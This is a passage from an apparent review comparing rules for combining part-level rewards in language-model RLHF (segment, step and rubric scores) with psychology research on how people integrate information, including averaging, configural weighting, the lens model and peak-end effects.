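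Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, score short phrases instead of tokens. A token such as "Brit" or "cod" means little by itself, and its contribution depends on later tokens that a reward model reading from left to right hasn't reached. Their method starts a new segment wherever the next token is hard to predict. They average the segment rewards to get the overall score because they looked through their dataset and concluded that the preferred responses were better on average. They say that other datasets may need a different rule. Reading examples is a much weaker basis for an aggregation rule than testing how raters respond when one part changes.

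They then train the language model to maximize the sum of the segment rewards, even though a weak extra segment can raise the sum while lowering the average. The method reduces this conflict by first subtracting the typical reward for a segment at that position, so a below-typical segment counts against the response. This correction seems essential. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers, removing the whole adjustment for position lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 31% to 20% and made the responses longer. With the adjustment, segment rewards also did better than token rewards (28%) and a single reward for the whole response (27%).

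### Sentence weights that depend on the whole response

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* learns how much each sentence should count. If d_i is the change in the reward model's output over sentence i, the overall score is

$$R=\sum_i w_i d_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

The model computes the vector k_i from the text up to the end of sentence i, and the vector q from the complete response. Their product is large when the two are similar in the respects the model has learned to compare. Because q depends on the complete response, rewriting the last sentence can change the weight of the first. The formula can therefore represent configural judgments, in which the contribution of one sentence depends on the others, even though it looks like a weighted sum.

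This flexibility may improve predictions, since the model was 2.7% better on average than an ordinary reward model on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of responses with known preferences. Better predictions don't show that people weight sentences as the model does, but the design at least doesn't assume a fixed weight for each sentence. Its weighted rewards also add up to the same score it learned from the preferences, so it avoids the mismatch between averaging and summing in Yin and colleagues' method.

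### Four ways to combine step scores

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1. Developers often use it to choose the best of several solutions, which requires a single number for each one. Suppose a four-step solution has scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The common rules give very different results:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.135 |
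| Minimum | lowest pᵢ | 0.3 |
| Average | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.675 |
| Last step | pₙ | 1.0 |

The right rule depends on what the 0.3 means. If it is the chance that the first step is correct, the solution probably contains a mistake and deserves a low score. If it is the chance that someone continuing from the first step would reach the correct answer, the problem was hard and the solution went on to solve it, so the last score is the right one.

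*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) traces the two meanings of a step's score to two ways of labelling steps. Human annotators or AI judges can mark whether each step is correct. In the cheaper Monte Carlo method, a language model completes the solution several times from each step (eight times in this paper), and the label reflects how many completions reach the correct answer. Monte Carlo labels are an unreliable measure of whether a step is correct, because a good model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step.

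Multiplying step scores is justified when each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps are, because the product is then the probability that the entire solution is correct. Monte Carlo scores all predict whether the final answer will be right, so multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using step scores to select the best of eight solutions. The last score worked significantly better than the product or the minimum with models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the reverse was true with models trained on labels from humans or AI judges.

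This affects comparisons between models. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's score as its correctness and uses the minimum step score to compare existing process reward models outside mathematics. One of them, Math-Shepherd, was trained on Monte Carlo labels and improved accuracy on mathematics questions by 1.7 points, compared with 4.8 for a Qwen model. Some of that difference may arise because taking the minimum doesn't suit Math-Shepherd's scores.

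Scoring each step also doesn't guarantee that the steps matter to the overall score. For four of the process reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. When step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, the lowest score largely decides which solution ranks highest, so these models were largely scoring the final answer.

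In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn step scores from the correctness of final answers alone. They object that adding or averaging step scores gives every step equal credit, and they assume instead that a solution is correct only if all its steps are. When they used the highest error probability among the steps as the error probability of the whole solution, the model gave meaningful output only at the last step and a trivial value everywhere else. The last score could depend on the entire solution, so the other scores were unnecessary.

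Their remedy is a weighted average of the error probabilities p_t, with weights proportional to exp(p_t/α). If three steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α is 0.2, the result is about 0.87, compared with a plain average of 0.37 and a maximum of 0.9. The worst step dominates, but the other steps still influence training.

Even when everyone agrees on the step scores, the rule for combining them can change which solution ranks highest. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. These rules can disagree only when solutions have different numbers of steps. For example, a solution with five steps scored 0.95 each ranks above one with ten steps scored 0.96 each by product (0.77 to 0.66), but below it by geometric mean (0.95 to 0.96).

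Zheng applied both rules to the same Qwen step scores for 32 solutions per question. The rules selected different solutions on 121 of 500 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 216 of 500 from the harder MATH-500. Yet both reached the correct answer on 447 of the GSM8K questions, and on MATH-500 the product reached it on 372 and the geometric mean on 369. Comparing accuracy on final answers therefore misses much of the disagreement, and the choice of rule could matter more than these figures suggest if people also care about the reasoning.

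In mathematics, a conjunctive rule hardly needs evidence from raters, because one false step invalidates a proof whatever raters think of the other steps. A person rating travel advice or a cover letter has no such reason to base the rating on the worst sentence alone. Scoring these responses by the minimum or product of their sentence scores would rest on an empirical claim about how people judge.

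### Adding up a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard way to turn a rubric into a reward:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if response y to prompt x meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The paper gives these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Another language model then checks the response against the criteria one at a time.

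Each check can apply to the whole response, so a rubric can easily handle interactions between segments, such as whether the conclusion follows from the opening. However, the formula is additive across aspects. With these weights, missing an essential criterion lowers the score exactly as much as missing one important and one optional criterion. A medical answer that leaves out an essential warning can therefore tie with one that includes it but misses two less important criteria.

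Several later papers object to this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) withholds the reward when an essential criterion fails. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes the sum for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist and ignoring how criteria depend on one another. For example, if one criterion requires the right drug and another requires a suitable dose, a response that recommends the wrong drug shouldn't earn half the credit for giving a suitable dose of it.

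Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the complete rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. They describe the fixed weighted sum as easier to control but sometimes brittle. The result suggests that a list of criteria can be useful without a fixed formula for adding them up, but it doesn't show how people combine criteria, because the judge was an AI.

A criterion's official weight may also differ from its actual effect on the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give each criterion a graded score based on how much more probable "yes" is than "no". A criterion's gain is the difference between its average score when a response meets it and its average score when a response doesn't. For one judge, the gains averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. Suppose three criteria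 have equal official weights, but two have gains of 13 and the third has a gain of 31. A response that meets only the first two then gets 26 points and loses to one that meets only the third.

When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, the share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 70%. One reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. A ranking counted as correct if responses that met more criteria ranked higher. The experiment therefore assumes that a response's quality is the number of criteria it meets, which a study of raters would have to test.

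The table lists the designs whose addition is harmless bookkeeping first, followed by those whose rule makes a real claim about raters.

| Design | Aggregation rule | What a part score may depend on | Bookkeeping or claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's token rewards | Sum | Prompt and text so far | Bookkeeping |
| Changes in the predicted final score | Sum | Prompt and text so far | Bookkeeping |
| Partial return over text | Sum | Prompt and text so far | Bookkeeping, if the rewards have no upper or lower limit |
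| Sentence rewards with learned weights | Weighted sum | Text so far for the rewards, whole response for the weights | Bookkeeping, since the weights can adapt to the whole |
| Partial return over a robot's behaviour | Sum | Current state and action | Claim: what happened earlier doesn't change a step's value |
| Token rewards between 0 and 1 | Average | Prompt and text so far | Claim: a few words at the end can't decide the judgment |
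| Segment rewards | Average to fit preferences, sum to train | Prompt and text so far | Claim: any segment of above-typical quality improves the response |
| Step-correctness scores | Product or minimum | Problem and steps so far | Claim outside mathematics: one bad step outweighs many good ones |
| Rubric rewards | Weighted sum | Whole response, one criterion at a time | Claim: criteria make up for one another at fixed rates |

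## How people combine separate pieces of information

Psychologists have tested several of these claims about raters, mostly with material much simpler than a chatbot's answer. In the classic task, a participant reads a few adjectives, imagines a person who fits them all, and rates how likeable that person would be. The adjectives are the parts, and researchers can measure how favorable each one is by asking people to rate it alone. Norman Anderson, who did much of the early work, published such ratings for 555 trait words in 1968.

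### Adding and averaging

In a 1965 experiment, Anderson's participants gave higher ratings to people with only two very favourable traits than to people who also had two moderately favourable ones. If participants were adding up the values of the traits, they should have done the reverse, because the extra traits are also good. Addition could still explain the result if moderately favourable traits had negative values, but then a person with only such traits would have to seem worse than a stranger. Averaging explains the result without that assumption, since adding a value below the current average lowers it.

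The same can happen with negative events. Seta, Haire and Seta (2008), in *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events*, found that people reacted more strongly to one highly negative event than to a highly negative event paired with a mildly negative one. When given a choice, they picked the pair. Averaging predicts this choice, though it is hard to defend as a preference.

In some settings, people add pieces of information rather than average them. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, participants compared two sets of incomes, one with the higher total and the other with the higher mean. When the incomes in a set belonged to one person or one family, participants tended to assign higher economic status to the person or family with the higher total. This makes sense because a family can pool its incomes, whereas traits such as kindness and punctuality can't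 be pooled. People may judge a list of restaurant tips more as they judge incomes, and an essay more as they judge personality, although this is a guess.

In a dissertation, Thompson compared many formulas for combining traits. Every formula that involved summation predicted more extreme ratings than people gave, and the results supported only formulas that distinguished redundant traits from distinct ones. An adjective that nearly repeats an earlier one should count less than one that adds something new, so its weight depends on what else the rater has read.

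### The set-size effect

Plain averaging does not predict the set-size effect, in which more information of equal value makes ratings more extreme. Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992) note in *Distributional Theories of Impression Formation* that people typically like someone with two good traits more than someone with one, and dislike someone with two bad traits more than someone with one. But the average of four traits each worth 9 out of 10 is 9, the same as for one trait.

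Anderson's explanation was that people start with an impression of their own, before they know anything, and average the traits into it. If that initial impression has value s₀ and weight w₀, and each of n traits has weight w, the rating is

$$R=\frac{w_0s_0+w(s_1+s_2+\dots+s_n)}{w_0+nw}$$

Suppose the initial impression is a neutral 5 and all the weights are 1. One trait worth 9 then gives a rating of 7, two give 7.67 and four give 8.2, but the rating never exceeds 9, however many are added. Adding weaker traits lowers the rating only if they are worth less than the impression the rater has already formed. Adding two traits worth 7 to the two worth 9 lowers the rating from 7.67 to 7.4, as in Anderson's experiment, but adding two worth 8 instead raises it to 7.8.

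If people judged the sentences of an answer this way, neither a sum nor a plain average of sentence scores would match their ratings. Adding a sentence as good as the rest would raise the rating, though by less each time, and adding a mediocre one could lower it.

The set-size effect is fairly well established, but the formula's explanation of it is less secure. *The set-size effect in personality impression formation is not an artifact* (1974) reports that the effect is highly reliable when the same people judge sets of different sizes, but often absent when different people judge each size. The paper argues that the effect is still real, since it also appears when people compare pairs of sets. In *Set-size effect in impression formation as a function of set homogeneity-heterogeneity*, Singh asked 30 people to rate 16 imaginary people, each described by four or eight traits. The formula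 predicted a similar effect for uniform and mixed sets of traits, but only the uniform sets showed an effect of the predicted form.

### When one bad part outweighs a good one

If every set has the same number of parts, adding and averaging both predict that changing one part will have the same effect whatever the other parts are. In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) in effect ran the swap test on pairs of misdeeds, which ranged from keeping a dime found in a telephone booth to poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barks. In one experiment, 100 students rated 25 pairs, and in another, 38 students rated 64.

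The best averaging formula correlated 0.94 with the mean ratings in the first experiment and 0.95 in the second, but its errors followed a pattern. For 85 of the 100 students, changing one act affected the rating more when the other act was mild than when it was serious. For example, pocketing a waitress's tip makes little difference to how someone is judged if they have also poisoned a dog.

Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, found the same pattern in judgments of likeableness. Three groups of 100 students each rated 25 pairs of adjectives, and in every group nearly nine in ten students showed it. One bad trait made a person dislikeable, and the other trait then had less influence. A simple formula describes this:

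$$R=\tfrac12(s_1+s_2)+\omega\,|s_1-s_2|$$

The first term is the average of the two traits. If ω is negative, the second term lowers the rating when the traits are far apart. The formula is equivalent to giving the better trait a weight of 0.5 + ω and the worse trait a weight of 0.5 − ω. The rating is therefore the average when ω is zero and the worse trait's value when ω is −0.5.

With an illustrative ω of −0.2, traits worth 8 and 2 give a rating of 3.8 instead of their average, 5. The weighting is configural because a trait worth 5 has a weight of 0.7 next to an 8 but only 0.3 next to a 2. These raters were somewhere between averaging and taking the minimum, so a designer who uses either rule will probably predict people's ratings slightly wrong. Jia and colleagues used a similar compromise for mathematics, a weighted average of step errors.

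The effect of some adjectives reversed depending on the adjective they were paired with. In a follow-up study, 130 people rated a hesitant, honest person less likeable than an aggressive, honest one, but a hesitant, rude person more likeable than an aggressive, rude one. Birnbaum suggests that an adjective such as "aggressive" can act like an adverb and strengthen the adjective it accompanies. A formula cannot reproduce this reversal if each trait has a fixed value and a higher value always raises the overall rating. Similarly, the advice to check recent sources helped one answer about South Africa's president and harmed the other.

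### Is the rating scale to blame?

The main pattern doesn't involve a reversal, so a change of scale might remove it. In Birnbaum's first experiment on likeableness, the interaction accounted for 5% of the variation in the ratings, and stretching the scale removed nearly all of the interaction. The students may have averaged the traits in their heads and then used the nine numbers unevenly, so Birnbaum ran three more experiments to test this explanation.

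One experiment varied how people gave their answers. Some students rated dislike instead of liking, some used a 20-point scale with a described person at each end, and some marked a position on a line. Others picked an equally likeable pair of adjectives from a list instead of giving a number. The pattern appeared with all four methods, so the nine-point scale is unlikely to have caused it, although the four methods could share some distortion.

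To check the scale itself, another experiment had ninety students rate pairs of adjectives in the usual way and also rate, on a nine-point scale, the difference in likeableness between two people described by one adjective each. The difference ratings came close to simple subtraction of the trait values, with no stretching of the scale. If we stretch the scale until the combined ratings fit an average, the same stretching makes the difference ratings no longer fit subtraction. Anyone who keeps the averaging formula therefore has to suppose that people used the same numbers differently in the two tasks.

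In the last and most convincing experiment, 195 students rated the difference in likeableness between two people, each described by two adjectives, on a scale where 5 meant no difference. When both people were understanding, but one was loyal and the other malicious, the mean rating was 7.58 in favour of the loyal one. When both were obnoxious, with the same second adjectives, it was 6.37. If people added the values of the adjectives, or averaged them with constant weights, replacing "malicious" with "loyal" would change the impression by the same amount in both cases, so the two ratings should be equal. No change of scale that preserves order can make them equal. Over four such comparisons, 170 students leaned in the direction Birnbaum predicted and 12 leaned the other way. The argument still assumes that people give higher ratings to differences that feel larger, but this is much weaker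 than assuming that they use the scale evenly.

### Why bad information might count for more

One explanation is that bad traits are more informative than good ones about how likeable someone is. Cruel people are seldom likeable, for example, while intelligent people may or may not be. Mellers and colleagues tested this explanation by asking participants to imagine 100 people with a certain trait and estimate how many they would dislike very much, dislike, feel neutral about and so on. The answers were less spread out for unfavourable traits than for favourable ones.

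In this model, each trait's weight is one divided by its standard deviation. Suppose "cruel" has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and "intelligent" has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. The prediction for a cruel, intelligent person is (2/1 + 7/2) / (1/1 + 1/2), or 3.67, well below the plain average of 4.5. On this view, cruelty dominates because it is more informative, and a very informative good trait could dominate too. An invented reference in a chatbot's answer might get extra weight for a similar reason, since it gives readers reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

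The weight of a piece of information can also depend on how credible the sources of the other pieces are. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) asked people to value used cars from the official list price and an estimate by a friend, and varied how much the friend knew about cars. Information from one source had less effect when the other source was more credible. This result contradicts additive models and averaging models with constant weights.

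### Which end dominates depends on the question

Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, calls a judgment conjunctive if it follows mainly the lowest part values and disjunctive if it follows mainly the highest. These values are positions on the scale being judged, so a high value can be bad. When someone judges how ill a patient is, for example, the most worrying symptom has the highest value. Birnbaum's students therefore judged likeableness conjunctively, but the same judgments would be disjunctive if expressed as ratings of dislikeableness. Higher values can still partly compensate for low ones in a conjunctive judgment, so this definition is weaker than a rule that uses only the lowest value.

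Ganzach reanalysed judgments that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected in the 1950s. Thirteen staff psychologists and 16 trainees had each looked at 861 patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality test with many separate scales, and placed every patient on an 11-step range from least to most psychotic. Ganzach fitted the following formula to each clinician:

$$Y=a+\sum_i b_iX_i+c\sqrt{\sum_i(Z_i-\bar Z)^2}$$

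Y is the judgment, the X's are the test scores, and the Z's are the same scores in standard units. The square root measures their scatter around the patient's own average. Two patients could have the same average on two equally important scales, one with two moderate scores and the other with one alarming and one reassuring score. A clinician should rate them about equally ill if c is zero, but should rate the second patient as more ill if c is positive. A positive c therefore indicates a disjunctive judgment.

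The average c was 0.105 for the trainees and 0.162 for the experienced staff, and it differed clearly from zero for 25 of the 29 clinicians. Both groups gave extra weight to the most pathological signs, the experienced staff more so. By contrast, an earlier study by Ganzach looked at judgments of child abuse cases in which one parent's attitude to the child was adequate and the other's was poor. Experienced social workers gave more weight to the adequate parent than laypeople did. Ganzach attributes the difference to training, which emphasized a family's strengths in social work and illness in clinical psychology. If so, no single value of ω will fit all raters, and a company's instructions might change its raters' ω.

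Curved part values could also produce the same positive c, for instance if a clinician regarded a rise from 80 to 90 on one scale as more serious than a rise from 50 to 60. Ganzach prefers the configural explanation because it is simpler, and cites Birnbaum's work in support, but the clinicians never took a test like Birnbaum's last experiment. The extra weight didn't make the experts more accurate. Their judgments correlated 0.285 with the hospital's diagnoses, compared with 0.281 for the trainees.

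### The case for linear judgment

Some judgments pass the test for additivity. Brehmer and Slovic, in *Information Integration in Multiple-Cue Judgments*, asked 97 students how attractive they would find jobs with various salaries and commuting times. Only 11 showed a significant interaction. In two further experiments with an invented disease, the few interactions came from single stray answers. Brehmer and Slovic chose tasks where they expected addition to work, and each student judged each job only twice, so small interactions would have been easy to miss. Still, it seems plausible that people come close to adding when the parts are separate quantities and neither changes what the other means.

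Judgments may also be approximately additive when none of the parts is very bad. In Birnbaum's first experiment on likeableness, pairs of favourable adjectives showed no significant interaction, although the last experiment suggested that an uneven rating scale had masked one. Judgments of chatbot answers might likewise look additive as long as none of the answers contains a serious error.

The largest body of evidence for linear judgment comes from research on the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised. It applies when people use several cues to predict something that researchers can check, such as a doctor judging from test results how long a patient will live. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the person's judgments and another to the actual outcomes. The lens model equation then splits the person's accuracy into components:

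$$r_a=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- r_a is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes;
- R_e is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes;
- R_s is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgments;
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums;
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained.

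*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. (The published 2008 version counts 249 tasks.) On average, R_s was 0.80, R_e was 0.79, G was 0.81 and C was 0.05. Putting these averages into the equation gives an accuracy of 0.53, close to the actual mean of 0.55. The term containing C contributes only about 0.02 of the 0.53.

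A formula fitted to a person's judgments usually predicts the outcome better than the person does. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. The formula's accuracy is G × R_e, which averaged 0.64 in these tasks, compared with 0.55 for the people. The formula applies the person's weights the same way every time, whereas people are inconsistent. It loses any useful knowledge that a weighted sum can't express, but on average, removing the inconsistency improved accuracy more than losing that knowledge reduced it. The formula's advantage was smaller when the judges were experts or had to find the cues for themselves.

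Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, confirmed the overall advantage in studies that used realistic tasks and gave people no feedback. Results varied widely. The formula's accuracy exceeded the judges' by 0.73 when students predicted other people's attitude scores from interviews, but fell short by 0.19 when students estimated IQ from inkblot tests. The advantage was larger when the outcome was objective than when it was a test score or another person's opinion. This matters for reward models, which often have only a rater's opinion to predict. If that opinion is the target, the formula loses accuracy when it discards anything systematic in the rater's judgment.

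### Why a good linear fit is weak evidence of adding

An R_s of 0.80 means that a weighted sum accounts for about 64% of the variation in a typical person's judgments. The rest could come from carelessness, cues the researchers didn't record, or a rule other than addition. Even a much better fit wouldn't show that people follow the formula, since the morality ratings fitted an averaging formula very closely but clearly violated it. Birnbaum points out that any rule under which better parts produce better ratings will correlate highly with a sum.

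Configural effects are easy to overlook if we consider only how much variation they explain. In Ganzach's study, the full formula explained an average of 58% of the variation in each clinician's judgments, and the scatter term contributed about one percentage point of that. Yet nearly all the clinicians showed the effect. It has little influence on judgments of patients whose scores are all similar, and much more on judgments of a patient with one alarming score.

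C is high only if a person's departures from a weighted sum match the outcome's departures, so its low average doesn't show that people rarely depart from a weighted sum. Even a high C may mean only that the person noticed a cue the researchers left out. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied them, which suggests that missing cues partly explain the higher values. Many of the papers didn't report C, and the meta-analysis counted it as zero for those papers. This was reasonable given how those experiments generated their outcomes, but the zeros aren't evidence of how the participants thought. If the outcome was a sum of the cues plus chance, a person could report the lowest cue in every case and still have a C of zero.

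## Peaks, endings and length in remembered experience

Those experiments used sets of adjectives or test scores, and their order hardly mattered to the researchers. A chatbot's answer has a beginning, a middle and an end, so experiences that unfold over time are in one way a closer comparison. In most of the experiments below, people watched, heard or felt something for between ten seconds and an hour, then rated it as a whole. Many also rated each moment as it happened, so researchers can compare the moment-by-moment ratings with the overall one.

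### Two moments instead of a sum

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, use a course of painful injections to explain the appeal of judging an experience by the sum of its moments. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted an additive measure of suffering. For a continuous experience, the sum is the area under a graph of feeling against time. This sum obeys temporal monotonicity, meaning that extra painful moments make an experience worse and extra pleasant ones make it better.

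The peak-end rule replaces the sum with an average of two moments:

$$R=\tfrac12\,(x_{\text{peak}}+x_{\text{end}})$$

Here x_peak is the most intense feeling during the experience and x_end is the feeling in its last moments. Every other moment has a weight of zero. The rule is configural, like the mean of the highest and last scores, which failed the swap test.

Duration neglect is the separate claim that the length of an experience has little or no effect on the overall judgment, apart from any effect it has on how people feel from moment to moment. If the overall judgment were a sum of those momentary feelings, an hour of steady pain would be judged twice as bad as half an hour of the same pain.

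Both 1993 papers describe a study by Varey and Kahneman in which participants read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes, then judged the whole episode. The table shows two of these episodes and, in the last row, a made-up third one.

| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Average | Mean of peak and end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
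| 8, 5, 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Participants judged the second episode less unpleasant than the first, although it had all the same discomfort plus five more minutes of it. Summing the discomfort predicts the opposite order, and no change of rating scale can fix that. But a plain average also ranks the second episode as less unpleasant, so this result doesn't show that people used only the peak and the end. To tell averaging apart from the peak-and-end rule, researchers need pairs like the first and third episodes, which have the same average but different endings.

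### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students short, plotless films, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some horrible (an amputation). Each film had a long version and one about a third as long. The students moved a slider to show how they felt while watching, then marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

Tripling the length of the pleasant films raised the average rating only from 50 to 53, which could easily be chance. The long version of a film of waves scored lower than the short one, at 45 against 51, even though the students' momentary ratings stayed positive throughout. Only 16 people saw each version. The longer versions of the unpleasant films were rated worse than the shorter ones, at 65 against 55. Fredrickson and Kahneman attribute this to the students' growing distress as the films went on. Once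 they controlled for peak and final feelings, the correlation between length and overall rating was close to zero for both kinds of film.

That last calculation controls for the peak, which may remove part of a real effect of length, because a longer film gives viewers more time to reach an extreme feeling. The films were also a poor test of peak and end against the average, since Fredrickson and Kahneman chose them to produce steady feelings. They report that the average feeling "offered no new information", as one would expect when the peak, the end and the average are similar.

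*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports a cold-water experiment that is harder to explain away, because it measures a choice instead of a rating. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but average discomfort fell from 8.3 to about 5.7 on a 14-point scale. Half the students had the long trial first. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

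Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. If the last 30 seconds hurt at all, a person who added up moments of pain would never choose the longer trial, whatever numbers they gave to each level of pain.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the same idea on 682 patients. It randomly assigned them to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients rated their pain every minute from 0 to 10. The change reduced pain in the final minutes from 2.5 to 1.7, and patients later rated the whole procedure 4.4 instead of 4.9 on a 10-centimetre line. Over the next five years or so, 53% of patients who had the modified procedure returned for another colonoscopy, compared with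 48% of the others, but this difference was significant only after adjustment for medical history and findings.

This trial supports the idea that a gentler ending improves how patients remember a procedure. It tests duration neglect only weakly, because the modified procedure took less than a minute longer on average. The variation among patients gives better evidence about length. Longer procedures were no less painful per minute, so they involved more pain in total, yet length correlated only 0.10 with remembered discomfort.

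One result from the same trial fits the peak-end rule less well. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33).

### The plain average does about as well

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. The peak and end together correlated 0.58 with the overall judgment (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which is a large effect by the standards of psychology and held up across the conditions they examined. Peak and end predicted judgments better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the amount of variation did. Length had essentially no effect.

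However, the average of all the moments predicted judgments about as well as the peak and end did. This considerably weakens the case against decomposing judgments, because an average is as additive as a sum when experiences are equally long. A designer who averages sentence scores could reasonably cite this meta-analysis in support.

The evidence on length still counts against the idea that people judge an experience by summing its moments. When an experience continues at the same intensity, the sum changes but the average stays the same. The finding on length is probably the most important one in this literature for a reward model that compares answers of different lengths, if it applies to text at all.

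The two rules can also have similar correlations and still make different predictions for some experiences. The peak and the end are part of the average, and experiences with a bad peak usually have a bad average too. The predictions differ when an experience is mostly fine with one terrible moment, or when it ends very differently from how it began. Experiments that keep the average constant and change only the order are therefore more informative than correlations.

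### Same total, different order

In *Combining Experiences Over Time* (Ariely, 1998), 20 people held a heated probe against their forearms for 10 or 14 seconds while its temperature varied between 45 and 48 °C. Some temperature patterns were mirror images of others, with the same total heat in the reverse order. People rated patterns that ended hot as more painful than their mirror images, by about one standard deviation of a person's ratings. A second experiment, in which 40 people put a finger in a vise, had a similar result.

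People therefore don't weight all moments equally. But this kind of order effect, taken alone, is compatible with an additive judgment. Suppose an experience has five moments, and the overall rating equals their average plus their trend, meaning the slope of the straight line that best fits them. With equally spaced moments, this works out as

$$R=0\,x_1+0.1\,x_2+0.2\,x_3+0.3\,x_4+0.4\,x_5$$

Pain levels of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 get an overall rating of 5 in that order and 3 in reverse. These judgments would pass the swap test, as would those of a rater who counts the last part twice. But a context-free part reward couldn't reproduce them, because it can't depend on a sentence's position in the response.

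The peak is more of a problem for additivity. In the vise experiment, peak pain still helped predict the overall rating after Ariely accounted for final pain, average pain, length and several measures of trend. Ariely cautions that separating the effect of the peak from that of the ending would require testing many more patterns of pain.

Ariely also came close to testing context-free summing directly, by fitting a formula that gave each level of pain its own value per half-second and added up the values, ignoring order. When people had rated their pain throughout, this formula explained 46% of the variation in overall ratings, or 45% after Ariely merged neighbouring levels to leave seven terms. A seven-term formula that included peak, ending and trend explained 68%. In the summing formula, time spent in mild pain got a negative value, as if it made the experience less painful. This is hard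 to explain if people sum their pain, since longer periods of constant mild pressure had no significant effect on ratings, but it fits averaging, because time in mild pain can lower the average.

Length had some effect in these experiments. Increasing the time in the vise from 10 to 40 seconds raised ratings by about half a standard deviation when the pressure changed, and by about half as much when it stayed constant. Ariely suggests that people adapt to steady pain. Duration neglect may therefore occur partly because studies used steady experiences, such as Fredrickson and Kahneman's films.

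### Dividing an experience into parts

A play can improve steadily without a break, or over three acts with intervals between them. When there are intervals, Ariely and Zauberman (2000) propose in *On the Making of an Experience*, people judge each act as it ends, remember that judgment but not how the act developed, and later combine these judgments by something close to a plain average.

In their worked example, a rater scores a play by averaging its mean enjoyment and its final enjoyment. If enjoyment rises from 4 to 9 in steps of one, the rater gives the play 7.75, and if it falls from 9 to 4, the rater gives it 5.25. If the rater instead applies the same rule to each of three equal acts and averages the results, the improving play gets 6.75 and the declining one 6.25. With six acts of one moment each, both get 6.5.

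To test this, Ariely and Zauberman played annoying sounds to 54 students. Each sound got louder, got quieter, or did one and then the other, but all had the same total intensity. Sometimes the sound was continuous, and sometimes five-second silences divided it into parts. The students rated how annoying each whole sound was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the sound ended | Continuous | With silences |
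|---|---:|---:|
| Getting louder | 81.5 | 74.3 |
| Getting quieter | 51.3 | 58.8 |
| Difference | 30.2 | 15.5 |

The silences halved the effect of the ending. They also raised one of the two ratings, which suggests that the students weren't just enjoying the break, since that should have lowered both. A second experiment produced the same pattern without pauses, when 120 students watched the value of an imaginary stock portfolio change either smoothly or in five steps.

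Ariely and Zauberman (2003), in *Differential partitioning of extended experiences*, confirmed in four further experiments that dividing an experience into more parts weakens the effect of its trend and makes people weight the parts more equally. They also found that dividing it at high or low points changes the overall judgment.

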